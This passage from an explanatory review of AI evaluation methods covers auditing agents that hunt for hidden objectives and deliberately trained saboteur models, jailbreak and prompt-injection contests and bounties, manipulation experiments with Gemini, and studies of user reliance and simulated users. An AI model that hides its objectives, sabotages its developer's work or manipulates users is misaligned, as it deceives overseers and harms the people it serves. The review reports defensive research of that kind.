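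Pooling the results of auditing agents is also harder than pooling those of attackers. An attacker who makes a hundred jailbreak attempts can usually see if one has worked, but an auditor has no comparable way to tell that its answer is right. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right 75% of the time, but someone would still have to pick the correct answer from ten confident reports. Similarly, another of Anthropic's agents found seven of ten planted behaviors by holding hundreds of conversations, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it had marked as potentially concerning.

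Later work shows how much the result depends on the way researchers plant and hide the problem. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the hidden-objective model from a publicly available one. An automated questioner could get the model to reveal its objective before it was trained to conceal it. After that training, the model almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the objective. This shows a limit of automated questioning, but no human teams examined this version, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better.

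In *AuditBench*, a larger test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. An agent with ordinary chat access identified the behavior in 35.5% of audits, and the best additional tool raised this to 58%. These figures are generous, because the agent could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

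Giving the agent summaries from a separate automated audit slightly lowered its overall success rate, to 30.9%, but the effect varied by behavior. The agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. A tool with a worse average can still find failures that a better one misses, so a developer choosing between tools has reason to keep more than the top scorer.

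Software can also examine a model without conversing with it. With the method in *Diff Mining* (2026), a program compares a model's word predictions before and after fine-tuning and lists the words that stand out. For the hidden-objective model, the list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language from another of the 52 biases) and "AI". These are strong clues, but an auditor still has to work out what connects them. The method also requires access to the model's predictions, which most outside testers don't have.

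The best result so far came from a person working with an agent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. An Anthropic researcher who audits models for real releases then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs.

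The agent had provoked the sabotage in all three models and had almost always flagged it in the individual transcripts. It lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report, because even the harmless models in this experiment behaved erratically and a few cases of real sabotage barely changed the averages. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts the agent had scored highest. Reading all 2,100 in two hours would have left less than four seconds for each, so the researcher needed the agent's scores to choose which ones to read.

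This was one game with one expert, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide. The agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that audits shouldn't rely on averages than that they will always need a person.

### One set of applications, three kinds of test

The studies so far compare testers who were looking for the same thing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot of its ARIA program, which compared different kinds of testing on the same applications. Five organizations submitted seven AI applications, each of which had to help plan a trip, suggest meals that fit a user's diet, or discuss a TV series without giving away the plot. In model testing, each application answered a few prepared prompts. Red-teamers tried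 to make it break its rules, and in field testing, people used it for its intended purpose.

NIST (2025) published example results for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application's answers are not valid and reliable.

| Kind of test | Application A: travel | Application B: TV | Application C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
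| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST used the highest of an application's three test scores as its overall score, and higher scores were worse. Each kind of test gave the highest score for a different application, so leaving out any one of them would have made one application look safer. For the meal planner, prepared prompts produced a much worse score than people who were deliberately trying to break it.

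The model test used only eight prompts for the meal planner and three for the TV application, so a few difficult prompts could have decided the result. The TV application's field-test score was high mainly because of the users' own ratings, which averaged 5.00 on the risk scale, while annotators who read the field-test conversations gave 3.58. Red-teaming would have scored higher than field testing for all three applications if only the annotators' ratings had been used. Which method found more therefore depends partly on whether users' own ratings count as findings.

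When NIST first asked trained annotators whether an application had broken its rules, they couldn't tell in 111 of 741 judgments. The scores also don't account for measurement uncertainty, which is why *Branching Out* (2025), a paper on the scoring method, does not use them to rank models. The scores support the conclusion that different kinds of test can disagree about the same product, but they can't show which kind is generally better.

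### Outside red-teamers and bug bounties

Developers increasingly turn attacks that people find into automated tests. For its June 2026 card on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic used a benchmark of prompt injections from a contest with thousands of red-teamers. The security company Gray Swan had kept attacks that worked on several models for developers to replay against new ones. Claude models had scored close to the maximum on this benchmark for several releases, and Anthropic decided to stop using it as its main comparison. The replacement contains 1,130 attacks from a newer contest with 28 scenarios.

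Replaying attacks from a contest makes human red-teaming repeatable, but it tends to favor newer models because contestants adapted their attacks to the models in the contest. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5's lower attack success rate is not directly comparable with Sonnet 4.6's, because only Sonnet 4.6 was a target in the contest. The company also uses adaptive automated attackers and ran a live bug bounty.

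Bug bounties have limits too, as the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed. Anthropic reported internal and external red-teaming of the model's cyber safeguards in its system card. According to HEAL Security, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours before launch had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request. Shortly after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

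Whoever was right, 1,000 hours without a success is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it is compatible with one success about every 330 hours, by the same reasoning as for clean conversations. A thousand equally skilled outsiders would together spend 330 hours on the model within 20 minutes of its launch. Bounty hunters may be better than the average outsider, which would make the result more reassuring, but a popular model also attracts some of the best attackers in the world.

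Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that the security firm 0DIN replayed its collection of known jailbreaks and found 11 that worked on Fable 5 on the model's first day. It counted 91 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. These findings are consistent with the bounty result because a jailbreak can work without being universal. The drop from 130 to 11 suggests real progress, but the figures are the security vendor's own, and 11 is a minimum because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing.

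### Costs and working conditions

Automated testing is cheapest when developers want to repeat the same test. *AuditBench* ran its agent 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. Hiring people to do this would have been far too expensive. People also can't take the same hidden-objective test twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Agents may therefore be the only practical subjects for measuring whether a new auditing tool helps.

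Human testing costs more per attempt, but cost per distinct failure found is a better measure. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* offered $14,600 to its top seven participants, plus $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The automated search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so extending a single run would not have helped much. The cost of automated testing should include the researchers' time spent building and adapting the software, as well as the cost of running it.

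Developers save expensive human testing for the models that worry them most. Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming sessions or trials with human participants on chemical and biological weapons for Sonnet 5, because the model was less capable than others the company had already assessed. This is a reasonable way to use limited expert time, but it means nobody was looking for the problems in this area that automated tests miss.

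*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) describes four groups of human red-teamers: hired experts such as doctors and security analysts, contractors employed through outsourcing firms, gig workers paid by the task, and unpaid members of the public. A study of "human red-teaming" may have used any of these groups, and there is little reason to expect a gig worker on a first assignment to find what a security analyst would.

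The work can also harm red-teamers. They may spend their days reading and writing about violence or abuse, which can cause distress and secondary trauma, and writing many variations of the same prompt is tiring. Some companies ask people from marginalized groups to draw on their own experiences of harm, which places an extra burden on them. Anthropic says that it works only with data platforms that share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces, and that its contracts include wellness standards for crowd workers, but these commitments aren't evidence of how the workers actually fare.

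Protecting people from this material is one of the main arguments for automating red-teaming. Zhang and colleagues agree that the harm is real but worry that automation could affect red-teamers as it affected social media moderators. Companies automated part of moderation to cut costs and process more posts. The remaining moderators had to work faster without more support, and software that wrongly flagged harmless posts could add to their workload. Many left, and some sued. The argument relies on this analogy rather than on a study of red-teamers, and the two jobs differ because a developer can decide how much its red-teamers have to read, while moderators work through a queue that users create.

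Zhang and colleagues want automation to make red-teamers better at their jobs and leave the important decisions to them. Software could generate variations on an expert's prompt, sparing the expert the most repetitive work. It could also introduce new workers to disturbing material gradually, or redraw a realistic image as a sketch so that a reviewer can judge it without seeing every detail. Treutlein and colleagues already divided the work similarly in their audit.

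## What goes wrong only when a real person is in the conversation?

While the red-teamers and auditors in the last section were looking for faults, participants in an interaction study usually have an ordinary goal, such as choosing an investment or working out a diagnosis. Some failures appear only in conversations like these. For example, a person can ignore a model's correct answer, or come to rely on the model because they enjoy talking to it.

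### How an interaction study works

Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation show the usual steps. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India through crowd-working platforms, where people do short tasks for pay. They ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health.

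In the finance experiments, participants thought they were trying out an investment platform. Each person first divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in pounds or rupees, between a steady fund and a riskier one. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third to a control group, which read information cards that favored one of the funds. The others discussed the choice with Gemini for at least five exchanges, and Gemini had hidden instructions to promote one fund. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques with half of this group and to avoid deceiving the other half. Everyone then divided the money again and could stake a small bonus on the result. At the end, the researchers explained that the funds were invented.

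The researchers recorded whether participants changed their minds and whether they would risk money on their new opinion. Researchers can use a judge model to look for manipulative wording in a transcript, but not to find out whether the wording worked.

A study's control group determines what the study can show. Google's cards were as one-sided as Gemini, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to one-sided information. Comparing Gemini with balanced information or a human salesperson would have measured something different. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers always name the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative the AI is compared with. It also advises against the common label "uplift study", because "uplift" suggests that AI will improve performance. In AI safety,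 the word often means an increase in people's ability to do harm.

Recruitment is harder when participants need particular knowledge. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers invited more than 7,000 people to a study of a pre-release model and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and just over 2,000 registered. People who sign up for such a study may have more free time, or more interest in AI, than those who don't.

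The cost of studies with real people varies widely. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid 650 online workers $5 each to answer a dozen questions, plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The basic pay came to $3,250. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would have been about $450,000.

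### Benchmark questions, asked by people

Chang and colleagues tested whether a model's benchmark score predicts how well people do with its help. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Each participant answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The researchers also put every question directly to each model 50 times.

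When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, or to 5 points if they had first tried to answer the question themselves. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would greatly overestimate how much more GPT-4o helps users than Llama does.

Part of the mismatch came from the benchmarks' answer format. Many benchmark runs make the model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through a problem. Scores from this method differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. When the researchers let the models answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. Developers can make this change without recruiting anyone, but the remaining 10 points come from what happens in the conversation.

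Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the person typing the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer. To see what went wrong in the others, the researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which the person got a question wrong that GPT-4o, on its own, had answered correctly all 50 times. In 36% of these, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the person submitted a different one. In the other 64%, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related but different question, sometimes leaving out an essential fact. The exact percentages are less certain because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations.

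Some participants also got the right answer to questions that the model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given them the correct answer, apparently because they had asked in a different way. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

The chatbots were still useful. When people answered a question on their own first, using a chatbot then led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with a chatbot.

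The study could understate the problem, because participants had the complete question on the screen, whereas someone with a real problem has to work out what to ask and may leave out even more. It could also overstate the problem, because 10 cents is little incentive to write a careful prompt.

### Missing symptoms and ignored advice

Medical questions show more clearly why people leave things out. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied 15 people who asked chatbots about their health. Seven were unsure of some details or couldn't remember them, such as when or how often a symptom occurred. They noticed that the chatbot ignored an issue if they left out a detail, so some guessed and then worried about the guess. One person realised only later that the problem was worse at night. Asking the chatbot for all its questions produced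 an overwhelming list. Fifteen people are too few to show how common these problems are, but the study does show how a conversation differs from a medical benchmark, which normally supplies the relevant facts at the start.

Even people with expert knowledge can do worse with a model's help than the model does alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group a physician was in graded the reasoning. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

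*Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the uncertainty around these figures. The benefit of giving physicians GPT-4 could plausibly have been from −4 to 8 points, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The advantage of GPT-4 alone over physicians with their usual sources is even less certain, with a range of 2 to 30 points.

The written cases contained the facts, so the physicians could have given them all to the model. They may have written poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial showed that much of the model's ability didn't carry over into the physicians' answers, but it didn't establish why, because it didn't measure any of these possible causes.

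People can also make the opposite mistake and trust a model too much. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* describes a small randomized trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies. Teams with a language model were neither faster nor more accurate than teams without one. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the other teams generally did better. Students with the model talked to each other less and often left the decision to it. Confidence rose in both groups, so asking the students how the session had gone would not have revealed the problem.

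Users sometimes reject a model's correct answers and sometimes accept its wrong ones, and these two mistakes are hard to fix together. A more assertive model might persuade a physician to accept a correct diagnosis, but it might also persuade a team of students to accept a wrong one. To find out whether a change helps, a developer needs to test it with the kinds of people who will use the model, both when the model is right and when it is wrong.

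### Laboratory work

The gap between a model's knowledge and a person's success may be wider when the task is physical. By 2025, leading models outperformed experts on some written biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help beginners do dangerous work. Hong and colleagues tested this by giving people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that require skills with both medical and dangerous uses. One group could use the internet, while the other also had the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

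The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with the models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without the models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with the models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

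Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had the models came to find them less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe in words.

Trials like this may be the wrong way to study laboratory skills. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out its procedure on volunteers, concluded that such studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do and give up on formal statistical tests. Hong and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since 22,600 hours of work did not settle its main question. Its step-by-step records were more informative than the final success rates, because the records showed people with the models getting further through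 most of the tasks. But a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs some estimate of how much it helps, and a description alone can't provide one.

### Changes in belief and behavior

In the studies so far, the model's text was often good but the person didn't benefit from it. The Google DeepMind experiments looked at how text can do harm and whether the amount of manipulative language in it predicts the effect on the reader.

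In the public policy experiments, a judge model checked each of Gemini's responses for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one technique in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. A developer who looked only at the text would conclude that Gemini was more than three times as manipulative when it had the instructions.

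The two versions nevertheless had similar effects on people. Both were more effective than the cards at strengthening participants' views, reversing them, and getting people to agree to sign a petition. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions, but with roughly 1,100 people per version, the experiments could easily have missed a difference of less than about 6 percentage points.

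Some techniques may even have backfired. People were less likely to adopt Gemini's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. But the researchers didn't assign the techniques at random. Gemini may have used fear mainly on people who were already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped.

Gemini's influence also varied by topic. It was greatest on financial decisions and smallest on health, where the version without instructions to manipulate did worse than the cards on one measure. The health cards were written as reviews by other users and were unusually persuasive, so part of this difference probably comes from the control group. Testing only health advice would have given a developer little reason to worry about financial advice.

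Changing someone's mind isn't necessarily harmful, and the experiments counted every change in the direction Gemini was promoting, including changes people made for good reasons. Gemini may simply have explained the funds better than the cards did. The experiments show that the model can influence people's decisions, but not that it left anyone worse off, because the researchers couldn't ethically let participants lose their savings.

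### Reliance over several weeks

A single conversation can't show what happens when people use a chatbot every day. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

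People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so heavy use may have been a cause of loneliness, a result of it, or both.

The trial also can't show that the chatbot caused reliance to grow. Every participant used one, so the researchers couldn't compare their feelings with those of people who spent the same month without it. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, when some of it may already have developed.

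The random assignment to text or voice allows firmer comparisons, but adjusting them for time spent can mislead. After that adjustment, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were about 0.1 points less dependent than text users on a five-point scale. Voice users also talked for longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users, and longer use was associated with more dependence. If voice makes people talk for longer, any dependence caused by the extra time is part of its effect, and the adjustment removes it.

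*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of change over time. Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting the model's internal activity, which allowed finer control than written instructions. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers randomly assigned them to 2,028 UK adults, who had a conversation of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

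After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Over the same period, participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and slightly faster among people with the warm versions. Most of this increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it isn't good evidence of steady growth.

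The effect of conversation topic is more convincing. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or politics. They measured reliance with questions such as whether people acted on the model's advice and wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions. The emotional group scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than the political group after one week, and 10.1 points higher after four weeks. Because the assignment was random, the topic is the most likely reason the gap widened.

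Using the warm versions for a month did not measurably improve participants' emotional or social health. About 23% of all participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers associate with dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will develop this pattern.

A developer that tested these models for a single session would have seen the warm versions at their most appealing and missed the growth in reliance. Testing only the two extremes of warmth would also have misled the developer, because a moderately warm version produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that level of warmth. Short tests of what users like have a similar weakness with flattery, which matters in A/B testing.

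### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of its safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI published this after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises.

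This failure can occur without a real person, since software can also produce a conversation of several hundred messages. But the interaction studies above would probably have missed it, as would a set of short questions. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial talked for about five minutes a day on average, whereas people in a crisis may talk for hours, return to the same subject repeatedly and reveal their intentions gradually.

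In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company also put the updated model's reliability in longer, more difficult conversations at over 95%, which means up to one in 20 of these cases could still go wrong.

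The problem also extends across separate conversations. Someone might express an intention to hurt a person in one chat and ask an innocent-looking question in the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry serious warning signs from one conversation to another for a limited time. The same update improved safe responses within long conversations by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% where the user might harm others.

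These percentages are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% are both improvements of 50%, but the first leaves four times as many failures. OpenAI also measured the improvement on conversations it had designed to resemble high-risk situations. The results are good evidence that the model now handles the tests better, but only indirect evidence that people in a crisis are safer. A randomized trial could provide more direct evidence, but no responsible researcher would give suicidal people a version with weaker safeguards for comparison.

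### Rare harms, missing groups and newer models

Apart from the ethical problem, interaction studies are too small to detect rare harms. Even if none of the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial had suffered a particular serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the same calculation as for clean conversations. In a product with 100 million users, that would be 300,000 people.

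Showing that a model causes a rare harm takes even more people, because some would have been harmed anyway. If a harm normally affects 1 person in 1,000 during the study and a chatbot doubles the rate, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Google DeepMind's nine experiments had fewer than half that many participants in total.

A study also provides little evidence about people it didn't recruit. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of US teenagers use AI companions, but they studied only adults. In the laboratory trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates, all recruited in the Boston area. The choice of participants can change the results. When Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in the UK or the US, they found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of these differences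 may reflect a general willingness to donate or sign petitions rather than a different response to AI, but a developer still couldn't have predicted the Indian results from those in the other two countries.

The people most at risk may be hard to study. Fang and colleagues found more emotional dependence among participants who had used companion chatbots before, but about 70% of their sample had never used one. An average across such a sample can hide a serious effect on a small group.

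Finally, most of these models are now out of date. The table lists the models and conditions behind the main results.

| Study | Model | Participants | Time with the model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 50 physicians | One set of written cases | Usual reference sources |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b | 650 online workers | Nine questions | Each model alone, and people alone |
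| Fang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 981 adults | 28 days | Other versions of the chatbot |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | 153 laboratory novices | Eight weeks | Internet without AI |
| Kirk and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | 2,028 UK adults | Four weeks | Colder versions of the model |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 10,101 people in three countries | One conversation | Information cards |

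The longer studies can't easily keep up with releases. OpenAI added GPT-5 partway through the laboratory trial, and the results appeared six months after the last session. SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for only 22 days before its release, which is too short even for a four-week trial.

Some of these findings will probably hold for newer models. People will still forget symptoms and ask incomplete questions, though a newer model may be better at asking for what is missing. Findings about a model's own behavior, such as how often it appeals to fear, are less likely to carry over. Developers can check whether a finding still holds by repeating the study with a new model, and Akbulut and colleagues have published their materials for this purpose. Each repetition needs its own control group, recruited at the same time, because otherwise a difference between two sets of participants could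 look like a difference between two models.

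## Can a simulated user stand in for a real one?

Interaction studies are too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model, so developers often have a language model play the user instead. This works only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one to cause the same failures, and if the model under test responds to it as it would to a person. Recent studies give reason to doubt that either condition holds.

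### How a simulated user works

A simulated user is a model that follows written instructions, which usually contain a persona, a goal, some facts to hold back until they become relevant, and a rule for ending the conversation. For example, the instructions might describe an impatient customer who wants a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, has a bag to check but mentions it only if asked, and leaves once the model being tested has confirmed or refused the booking. Software passes messages between the two models until the simulated user stops.

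Much of the research on simulated users relies on tau-bench, a benchmark of 165 customer-service tasks, 115 for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent under test can look up and change records but must follow the company's policies. It can't see the simulated customer's instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants. At the end, code compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

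Simulated users appeal mainly because they allow multi-turn tests at close to the price of an ordinary automated evaluation. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) expected people to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tau-bench tasks. At that pace, going through all 165 tasks once would take about 26 hours of people's time, while software can run the conversations in parallel. Developers can also use simulated users in tests that would be unethical with real people, such as a disinformation campaign.

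### The same tasks with real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in the role of the customer in tau-bench. The agent, always GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, completing 77.8% with the most favorable one. A developer who relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail about 22 in 100 tasks, but with people it would fail about 36.

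The simulated customers were easier to serve. The table shows the share of customer messages in which people and simulators did certain things.

| Behavior | People | Simulated users | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Polite wording | 19.9% | 39.2% | Seshadri and colleagues |
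| Question to the agent | 9.8% | 18.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Expression of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |
| Change of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) | Zhou and colleagues |

Simulators also tended to supply too much information at once. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, where a real one just asks for help with a return. The agent never has to work out what is missing. When a conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely suggested another way forward. The evidence on complaints is weaker, because the researchers counted certain words across whole conversations without checking whether those words followed a mistake by the agent. They also didn't vary these habits one at a time, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed to the higher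 scores.

Developers train most language models to be clear and helpful, which probably makes them bad at playing difficult people. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), which covers training counselors with simulated patients, describes resistant and deceptive patients as particularly hard for such models to play. Trainees especially need practice with these patients, and developers likewise need to know how a model handles a customer who is angry or lying.

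A simulator that produces lower scores isn't necessarily more realistic. Zhou and colleagues included four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write more like people. The agent did worse with all four than with real customers, apparently because the models played their roles badly. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

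More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users either. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the agent matched those of people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 (74.7 versus 73.5). Stronger models tended to be more realistic within OpenAI's GPT series, but not reliably in other families.

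A simulator can also produce roughly the right success rates while behaving very differently from people. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Its rates with two groups of people differed by nearly as much, 8.1 points. But GPT-4o's style was much less human than that of most other simulators. A developer who checked only the success rates would have considered GPT-4o a good substitute, and might then have used its conversations to study how customers phrase requests.

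### Errors that cancel out

Seshadri and colleagues ran a smaller comparison with GPT-4o as the agent. To select tasks, they first ran each of the shop's tasks five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This selection set the average success rate with simulated customers at 50% across the 18 tasks. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2%.

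The agent's average success rates with simulated customers and with people are close, but the rates differ at individual levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulators make hard tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy.

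Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from the way the researchers chose them. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably ended up in the hardest group by chance. A second set of simulated runs would have produced some successes too. The selection method can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39% on the moderate tasks. But there were only three tasks at that level, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

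The choice of simulator also affects the score. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer that upgraded its simulator between releases could report a nine-point improvement in an agent that hadn't changed. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old simulator or by rerunning the old agent with the new simulator.

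Conversations with simulated customers also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was usually the source of the problem. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would concentrate on making the agent carry out clear instructions correctly, although real customers would more often need it to notice when their instructions are unclear. Blaming the customer is a matter of judgment, since a better agent might have prevented the mistake by asking a question.

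### Different kinds of customer

A standard simulator imitates only one kind of person, but real users vary. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%), although only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group. The overall difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but they didn't recruit the groups in a way that could isolate the effect of dialect.

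The simulated average of 50% almost exactly matches the result for speakers of Standard American English. A developer who checked the simulator only against these speakers would miss an 11-point drop for another group of customers. Differences between young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria and those in the US were smaller and not statistically significant.

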